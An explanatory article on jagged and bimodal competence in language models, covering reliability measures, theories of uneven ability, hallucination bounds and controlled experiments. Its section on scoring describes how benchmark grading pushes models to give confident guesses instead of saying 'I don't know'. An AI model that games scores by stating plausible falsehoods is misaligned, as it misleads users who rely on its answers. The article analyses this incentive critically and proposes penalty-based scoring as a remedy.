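# Bimodal Competence in Generative Models: Which Tasks They Do Well and Which They Fail

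## What bimodal competence means and how reliability is measured

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The best-known type is the large language model, which underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems do some tasks as well as an expert or better but fail at others that look no harder to a person, often in the same confident tone. Researchers call this uneven competence, or "jaggedness". Bimodal competence is the stronger claim that, on most tasks, a model succeeds either almost every time or almost never.

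Two results from late 2026 show how widely the abilities of generative models vary. In September, a group of about 10,000 AI agents (programs in which a model plans steps and uses tools) solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents needed 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published in November, is a test of questions that most people find easy. In one question, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

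The comparison is loose because the proof came from an unreleased model working in a very large team, while the mug question went to other models answering alone. But the same gap appears within single models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, many of which involve counting shapes, regions or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, which ranked high on reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5%, and the best of the six models tested solved 10.6%.

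### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described uneven competence in computers in 1988. He noted that they could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) connect his observation to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

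The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with management consultants that first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. The working paper described a frontier with some tasks inside the reach of AI and others, seemingly just as difficult, outside it. The 2026 journal version focuses instead on whether AI assistance makes people's work on a task better or worse. A task can fall on different sides of the frontier under the two descriptions, because a person may catch a model's mistake or may follow it.

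In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He added that some things work and some fail, and "it’s not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's history, records that a co-author of the consultants study replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have seen it before.

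People are uneven too. A good chess player may be a poor cook. But according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one human skill often predicts similar skills, and this inference fails for AI systems. Morris and colleagues therefore define jaggedness relative to people, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the human population counts as smooth. They propose converting the model's score on each task to a z-score by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation. They cap extreme values, at three standard deviations in their example. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks. In a two-task illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. The newer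 model is smoother by this measure, though two tasks are far too few for a firm conclusion.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked, so two attempts at the same question may diverge at a single word and end in different answers.

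Repeated attempts at the same task often differ even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found that outcomes varied from run to run. Part of the cause is that computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the program picks, and everything after that token may change too.

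Language models learn to write fluently when developers first train them to predict human text. True and false sentences share grammar, vocabulary and tone, so a model can sound like an expert even where it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes how users typically get a crisp, correct answer to one prompt, then a plausible and confidently wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

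Bayes' rule shows how little a reader learns from good prose about whether a model's answer is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of a model's answers are right, and that 99% of the right answers and 98% of the wrong ones are well written. The odds that a well-written answer is right are then 9 × 0.99/0.98, or about 9.09 to 1, so good prose raises the probability that an answer is right only from 90% to about 90.1%. Good prose is usually stronger evidence when the writer is human, since someone who writes fluently about tax law has probably studied it.

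### Measures of success over repeated attempts

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one right answer is weak evidence that the next will be right. The basic measure is the success rate, *p*, which is the share of repeated attempts at the same item (one question or task in a test) that a model gets right. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct output, both across repeated attempts at an item and across close variants that change the wording, numbers or layout but test the same skill.

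Two measures capture this difference for repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, then for one item

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its items. When k = 1, both equal ordinary accuracy, also written pass@1. Programmers adopted pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which every failure reaches a customer. Kelly and colleagues call pass@k a capability ceiling and pass^k a reliability floor. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead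 treats the average success rate of single runs as capability, which is a stricter standard than succeeding once in several tries.

Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 15 successes in 20 attempts, that gives 1,365/4,845, or 28%, for pass^4. Raising the observed rate of 75% to the fourth power gives 32%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show that this shortcut overstates reliability on average. They also warn against treating a row of failures as proof of inability. A model with a true success rate of 10% on an item will still fail it 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

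The two measures can move separately. Milletarì and Kundu's *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks. Average success rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points in all five business areas. But at pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Most likely, the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do, and added few new ones.

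### Measures of confidence

Another group of measures assesses whether a user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. All of them need a confidence score for each answer. Rabanser and colleagues got these scores by prompting each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

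Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

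Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A system can abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, so that it answers fewer questions and, ideally, makes fewer errors. This only works if its confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models are both 90% accurate. Model A always solves the same nine items in ten and always fails the other. Model B has a 90% chance of solving each item.

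| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% |
| Variance of success rates between items | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average variance between attempts at one item | 0 | 0.09 |

The last two rows add up to 0.09 for both models because, for any model with average success rate μ, the variance between items plus the average variance within items equals μ(1 − μ). With one attempt per item, we can estimate only this total. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have equal accuracy even if one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails at random. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run.

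The two models require different precautions from users. A tester can identify Model A's failures in advance by running each kind of item several times and finding the kind that always fails. A person can then handle that kind, and the rest needs little checking as long as the items in real use resemble those in the test. Testing can't locate Model B's failures in this way. More of it only confirms that the model is right 90% of the time on every kind of item, so someone has to check every output. Model B is still the better tool when outputs are easy to check, because four attempts and an automatic test will yield a correct answer 99.99% of the time, whereas retrying doesn't fix Model A's failures.

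The two models also differ in how much confidence scores can help. If both assign 90% confidence to every answer, both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (both have an AUROC of 0.5). Model A could do much better by giving 100% on the nine items and 0% on the tenth, or by abstaining on the tenth. For Model B, no score based only on the question can improve on a flat 90%, so a useful warning would have to come from the answer itself, such as an error in its working.

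Real agents show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which are divided into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. On the "divert" tier, agents failed the same tasks repeatedly, and 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts. On the "stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, as Model A's would, while GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

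### Uneven, over-dispersed and bimodal success

Writers on jaggedness often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that success varies between tasks. Any test will show some variation, even for Model B, which has the same success rate on every item. If Model B attempts each item four times, it will succeed every time on about 66% of items, fail once on 29%, and fail two or more times on 5%. A reader of those results might wrongly conclude that the model had mastered some items and was shaky on others.

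A stronger claim is that success varies more between items than chance allows, which statisticians call over-dispersion. If the true rate were 90% on every item, with four attempts per item, chance alone would give the observed rates a variance of 0.09/4, or 0.0225. Model A's observed rates have a variance of 0.09, which shows that its true rates differ between items. Ordinary differences in difficulty can produce the same excess, as when a model does well on easy sums and badly on hard ones. The uneven competence that interests most writers also requires that people judge the failed items to be similar to the solved ones, or easier.

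Over-dispersion also makes benchmark scores less precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, drawing each task's true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 attempts as independent and 7.3 points when they allowed for differences between tasks.

That simulation also shows why over-dispersion is not the same as bimodality, since its true rates vary enormously but have no peaks. Success is bimodal when the rates cluster near 0 and near 1. A standard deviation, including the one in the jaggedness index, measures the spread of the rates but not the shape of their distribution. Seeing the shape requires many attempts per item, because with one attempt each, every item scores 0 or 1 and any model looks perfectly bimodal. Comparing pass@k with pass^k gives a rough check. The two are close when nearly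 all items are at the extremes, as they are for Model A. A wide gap suggests that many items are in the middle, where a model "can sometimes complete a task but cannot do so consistently" (*Claw-Eval*, 2026).

The shape of the distribution of success rates also depends on the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, average success is 35%. With an even split, it would be 50%, and the two peaks would be equally high. When choosing their starting questions, Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some model had failed. A benchmark filtered this way will have a different distribution of success rates from an office's daily workload.

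So a prospective user needs to know much more than a figure of 90%. They need to know why a model succeeds on one task and fails on a similar one, whether anything in the answer or in the model that produced it can reveal an error, and whether a tester can find the failing tasks before someone relies on the system.

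## Theories of why competence is uneven and errors sound confident

The simplest explanation of uneven competence is that training data covers some tasks much better than others. Other explanations are based on the model's training objective, the form in which it receives text, or the kinds of answer that a program can grade automatically. None of these fully explains why a wrong answer sounds as confident as a right one. The best-known explanation for that comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from examples.

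### Gaps in the training data

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, turned the data explanation into a mathematical model. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and assumes that each task has one correct answer, a number. The difference between the answers to two tasks is random, with variance equal to the distance between them, so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI has the exact answer at randomly located points on the line, which Gans calls knowledge points. Everywhere else it interpolates by drawing a straight line between the answers at the two nearest knowledge points. Under these assumptions, no other method has a lower average squared error.

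If two neighbouring knowledge points are a distance X apart, and a task lies a distance d from one of them, the variance of the AI's error is

σ² = d(X − d)/X.

The variance is zero at either end of the gap and highest in the middle. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 for a task one unit from the end and 2 for a task at the midpoint. Averaged over a gap of length X, it is X/6. Longer gaps therefore produce more total error, both because they contain more tasks and because the average error on those tasks is larger.

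Gans compares the knowledge points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones. Averaged over the distance walked, the span length is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the average a walker experiences is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. Here the standard deviation is 3 and the mean is 5, so the multiplier is 1.36. When knowledge points fall completely at random, as in Gans's main case, CV is 1 and the multiplier is 2. A benchmark that took one item from each gap would then show half the error that users encounter.

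Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span falls to 2.5 metres and the experienced average to 3.4, and the average error halves. But the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, and the multiplier is still 1.36. Gans uses this to explain how larger models can improve steadily on benchmarks yet still fail in surprising ways. In his model, the error on a given task never rises as coverage grows, but relative unevenness stays the same unless developers choose where the new knowledge goes. Doubling adds two pylons to every ten metres of bridge. If both divided the 8-metre span into three equal parts, the experienced average would fall to about 2.5 metres instead of 3.4.

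Unevenness does the most harm when users can't see where the pylons are. Someone who needs an average span under 6 metres would accept this bridge because of the 5-metre figure, although the spans they actually cross average 6.8 metres. With a map of the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. A good confidence score would likewise show users where a model is reliable.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks arrive evenly along the line. In practice, people probably ask most often about common subjects, which also have the most written material. Users would then meet fewer gaps than the formula predicts. A later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), allows for this by giving each organisation its own mix of tasks. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation gives the system most often are the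 ones the system handles worst. The invented figures below show one system in two offices.

| Task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of work, office A | Share of work, office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 2% | one third | 60% | 20% |
| Summarising reports | 4% | one third | 30% | 20% |
| Reading tables | 24% | one third | 10% | 60% |
| Average error | | 10% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

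Both offices bought the same product, but office A does better than the benchmark suggests and office B does worse. Gans concludes that providers should publish results by task category so that buyers can reweight them.

Both versions predict that failures will concentrate where training data is thin and will shrink when developers add data there. Testing this requires an independent measure of how far apart two tasks are, because tasks that look alike to a person may be far apart for a language model. Without such a measure, researchers can attribute any surprising failure to a gap in the training data after the fact. The first version also leaves out variation between attempts, so the same task always gets the same interpolated answer. If an answer counted as right whenever its error was small enough, every success rate would be exactly 0 or 1. That result would follow from the simplification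 and would not be evidence that real models are bimodal.

### Next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, look for the cause in the training objective. Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression, and people then use it for other tasks, such as arithmetic or counting. McCoy and colleagues predict that the original task will still affect performance on the new ones, much as the human spine, which evolved for life on four legs, gives people back pain now that they walk on two. They expect a model to be more accurate when the task is common in its training text, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They predict these effects even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

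In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet.

Gaps in the training data could explain that result equally well. The prediction about answers is more distinctive, because the task stays the same and only the probability of the correct output changes. GPT-4 correctly counted a string of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in ordinary text than 29. In cipher experiments, GPT-4 was much more accurate when the decoded message was a likely word sequence.

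Suppose, for illustration, that a model is counting letters and the correct answer is 29. Its count is unreliable and favours 29 over 30 by only 3 to 1, while 30 is ten times as common in text. If the model combines the two sources of evidence using Bayes' rule, the odds are 10 to 3 in favour of 30, and it will usually give the wrong answer. If its count favoured 29 by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of 29, and the preference for common numbers would do almost no harm. On this view, the pull towards probable text matters most where the model's working is unreliable. Such an error may also read more smoothly than the correct answer, since the model has replaced unusual text with more common text.

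McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word training, and not the training that follows it, because they reasoned that next-word training lasts much longer and so shapes the model more. That left open whether their predictions would hold for models also trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, tested o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind. On many of the tests, o1 did substantially better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on probability in the same ways. We would expect this result if better reasoning reduces the influence of common text without removing it.

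### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some failures, such as spelling errors, have a narrower cause. A language model receives text split into tokens, each represented by a number. The word DEEPSEEK might become the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The numbers don't show which letters a token contains, so the model has to learn each token's spelling indirectly from its training text.

Tokenization makes it hard for models to count letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but the model replied 2 or 3 all ten times. Two other companies' systems did no better, and some of their answers were as high as 6 or 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as V3, spelled the word out letter by letter and then counted correctly. Spelling a word out puts each letter into the text separately,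 where the model can process it. The model therefore already had the spelling information, and a better procedure let it overcome the obstacle created by tokens.

This explanation predicts that errors will appear in tasks that depend on spelling and become rarer when the letters are separated. It explains few other errors. In an example Karpathy has used, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. Leading models may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there, and this mistake has nothing to do with spelling.

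### Training on answers that a program can check

After next-word training, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The program can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution or run a set of tests on code. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) explains that rewards are "verifiable" when a fixed procedure can label an answer correct or incorrect, and that mathematics and code are the typical cases.

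Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, argues that this kind of training causes the jagged pattern. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each attempt. A coding problem meets all three conditions, while a negotiation with a real supplier meets none, because nobody can restart it, each attempt takes days, and people may disagree about whether the result was good. Karpathy expects models to improve quickly at tasks they can practise, possibly surpassing top experts. At tasks that call for creativity, strategy or common sense, they have to improve through imitation or through whatever carries over from practising other tasks.

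The record in mathematics, including the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof, fits this argument. But mathematics and programming also have huge written literatures, so an explanation based on training data would predict the same success.

The simple form of the argument doesn't explain why models were notorious for miscounting letters, since a program can instantly check the answers and generate endless practice questions. Karpathy (2026) adds further conditions in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written summary of a talk, which he read and posted on his blog. In this version, a peak in capability depends roughly on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Companies build more practice environments for skills that customers pay for, such as programming, and many checkable tasks never get one. To illustrate data coverage, he uses chess, which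 GPT-4 may have played better than its predecessor mainly because OpenAI put much more chess into the training data, rather than because of general intelligence.

The wider version covers more cases but is much harder to refute. If a model fails at a checkable task, one can always suppose that its developer gave the task too little attention. Outsiders can rarely verify this, because companies don't publish full lists of what they train on.

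A controlled experiment can avoid the problem by controlling the training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, several different courses of reinforcement learning. Each course used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with the solution or from a reward model, a separate network that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. The reward model had no access to the solutions. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

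| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

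The conversation scores support Karpathy's view. Training with a checker improved conversation, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half that of chat training. General-Reasoner-4B was trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, but its score of 30.3% on the same test didn't close the gap.

The mathematics and code scores are evidence against a strong form of the argument. Chat training, in which no program checked the answers, raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training with a checker. The two were also nearly equal on the code test HumanEval. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the improvement was not only in the neatness of the answers. Mathematics training with a checker had a clearer advantage on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, and on MBPP, a second code test, where it scored 61.1%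 compared with 56.4% for chat training. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may reflect correctness and sound reasoning because people prefer answers that have them.

In this experiment, another language model judged the conversations, and a test of preference naturally favours a reward model trained on human preferences. The models were also small and the training short, so the results can't show what happens when a company has a model practise mathematics for months. They do show that the first large gains don't require a checker.

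These results also bear on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. On Milletarì and Kundu's simulated business tasks, the gain from training almost vanished once the model had five attempts. On AIME, Yin and colleagues' trained models still outperformed the base model when each had 32 attempts, so training sometimes does let models solve new problems.

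The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks can also move. *RLPR* (2025) proposes a reward for subjects that have known answers but no reliable checking program. The reward is based on the probability that a language model assigns to the known answer after its reasoning, so reasoning that makes the right answer more likely is rewarded more. By Karpathy's argument, some of the present unevenness should fade if methods like this work widely. The hardest cases would be tasks for which nobody can supply a known answer.

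### Why a model produces plausible falsehoods

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to next-word training and to the way researchers score models afterwards.

They first connect writing a text with judging whether one is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains only valid texts. A base model, trained only to predict the next word, assigns every text a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

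They then define an easier job, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Half the test consists of texts drawn from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job with a simple rule that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let m be the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. Then

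err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates texts that the rule accepts and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof is short. The rule can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can accept an error. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of all errors that the rule accepts is no larger than the probability that the model generates an accepted error.
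- It can reject a valid text. The fraction of valid training text that the rule rejects is at most the probability that the model generates a rejected text, plus δ. Such a text is either an error or a valid text with a probability of at most 1/|E|, and valid texts of that sort have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.

The two halves of the test count equally toward m, so their fractions add up to 2m. The corresponding probabilities add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which gives the bound.

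For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem for questions and answers, |V|/|E| is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the rule misjudges 10% of the test, the model's error rate must be at least 19.5% minus δ. Any base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state false ones, whatever its internal design.

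The bound is useful only if δ is small, and next-word training tends to make it small. If a model generated the accepted texts too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by the same constant and rescaling the rest would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change. A base model with a small δ is calibrated in this limited sense. Later training can undo this calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

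### Facts that appear once

The second theorem concerns facts with no pattern behind them. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out another person's, so it can only memorise them. How many it will lack depends on how many never appeared in its training data, which Alan Turing found a way to estimate. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people who appear in it only once, then roughly 20% of further statements drawn in the same way will be about people who aren't in the sample. The theorem uses facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing, and doesn't assume that models forget them.

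Let s be the share of training examples that are facts appearing once, and let N be the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. When N is large and δ is small, the error rate is therefore at least about s. This is the source of the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size can be substantial, however. With s at 20%, δ at zero and a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 7.7%. With a hundred million examples, it guarantees about 18%. The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which dealt with text generated without a question and didn't allow for "I don't know".

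In theory, competence on arbitrary facts should also be close to bimodal. A model will almost always give Einstein's birthday correctly, because the date appears often in its training data. If it guesses the birthday of someone who never appears there, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. A test that mixed the two kinds of question would have success rates near 1 and near 0, with few in between. By contrast, a model's tendency to favor probable text should make accuracy decline gradually as answers become less common. Different mechanisms may therefore produce different distributions of success rates, and a benchmark with several kinds of task will blend them.

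### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. To earn the point, the guess must be specific, such as "30 September" rather than "some time in autumn". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

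They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold t, award one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

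At t = 0.5, the penalty for an error is 1 point. At t = 0.75 it is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds), and at t = 0.9 it is 9. With a 9-point penalty, the expected score for answering is −1 point at 80% confidence (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) and half a point at 95%. Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right justifies an answer.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several school examinations have used. The new part is stating the threshold openly and building it into the main benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much, because a model that abstained honestly would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

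### Objections and limits

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be a very poor model of human language, though, and the theorems show that a model without errors can't also match its training text in the way that δ measures. The bounds therefore apply to base models, and later training can avoid them by giving up some of that match.

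A second difficulty is how the 2023 framework defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on that framework, points out that it counts a statement as a fact if the statement can occur in the source of the training documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting researchers define the set of errors themselves. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect flawed text to raise error rates, so the lower bounds would still hold.

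The theorem about facts that appear once can't explain failures on tasks that follow a rule, because it assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK follows from the spelling, and 7/5 of 328 follows from arithmetic, so a system that has learned the rule can answer questions it hasn't seen before. Kalai and colleagues explain these failures with the general link between writing answers and judging them. If no model of a given type can separate valid from invalid answers, every model of that type must make errors. They prove this for trigram models, an older technology that predicts each word from only the previous two. After the words "completely out of", such a model can't use the "she" or "he" that began the sentence. If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

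That argument works because trigram models are simple enough to analyse. Nobody can calculate in advance how well the best possible version of a modern language model would judge arithmetic or letter counts. The theorem guarantees that poor judgement leads to errors, but researchers can't use it to predict which rule-based tasks a model will judge poorly. McCoy and colleagues' account is more useful for such predictions because researchers can estimate how common a task or an answer is before they run the test.

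The scoring argument proves that guessing is the best strategy for a model that maximises its benchmark score, but it doesn't measure how far developers train for those scores, or how often their models guess as a result. The proposed remedy also works only if a model can usefully estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident in both its true and its false answers would attempt every question at t = 0.9 and be penalised for the false ones. A search engine wouldn't remove the problem either, because ordinary scoring still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful, and looking things up may not help a model that has miscounted.

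## Experiments that change one feature of a task

Researchers test explanations of uneven competence by building pairs of tasks that need the same skill but differ in one feature, such as a number or the order of the words. A list of a model's failures can't show which explanation is right, because failed tasks differ from solved ones in many ways at once. If a model succeeds much more often on one version of a pair, the feature that differs is the likely cause. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a study of probability problems, uses the term "token bias" for one such difference, between problems worded like those in the training data and equivalent problems reworded.

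The inference fails if the change also makes the task harder. Replacing 7 with 7,000 in a word problem keeps the method the same but requires more arithmetic. The inference also fails if the sample is too small. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, renamed the symbols in 30 problems, so that P became Foo and Q became Bar. Gemini 3 then solved 10 problems instead of 12, while GPT-5.2 solved 22 instead of 20. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The trial rules out a collapse in performance when symbols are renamed, but not a modest effect.

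### Ciphers with probable and improbable messages

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding moves each letter back the same number of places, whatever the message. This makes ciphers a good way to test the theory that next-word training pulls models towards probable text.

McCoy and colleagues began with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens and kept the sentence grammatical ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the least probable set, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, leaving the first and last words in place. Shuffling changes only the word order, so rare words can't explain its effect.

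GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. This gap is unlikely to arise because tokens hide the spelling of words, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 likewise got 97% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one.

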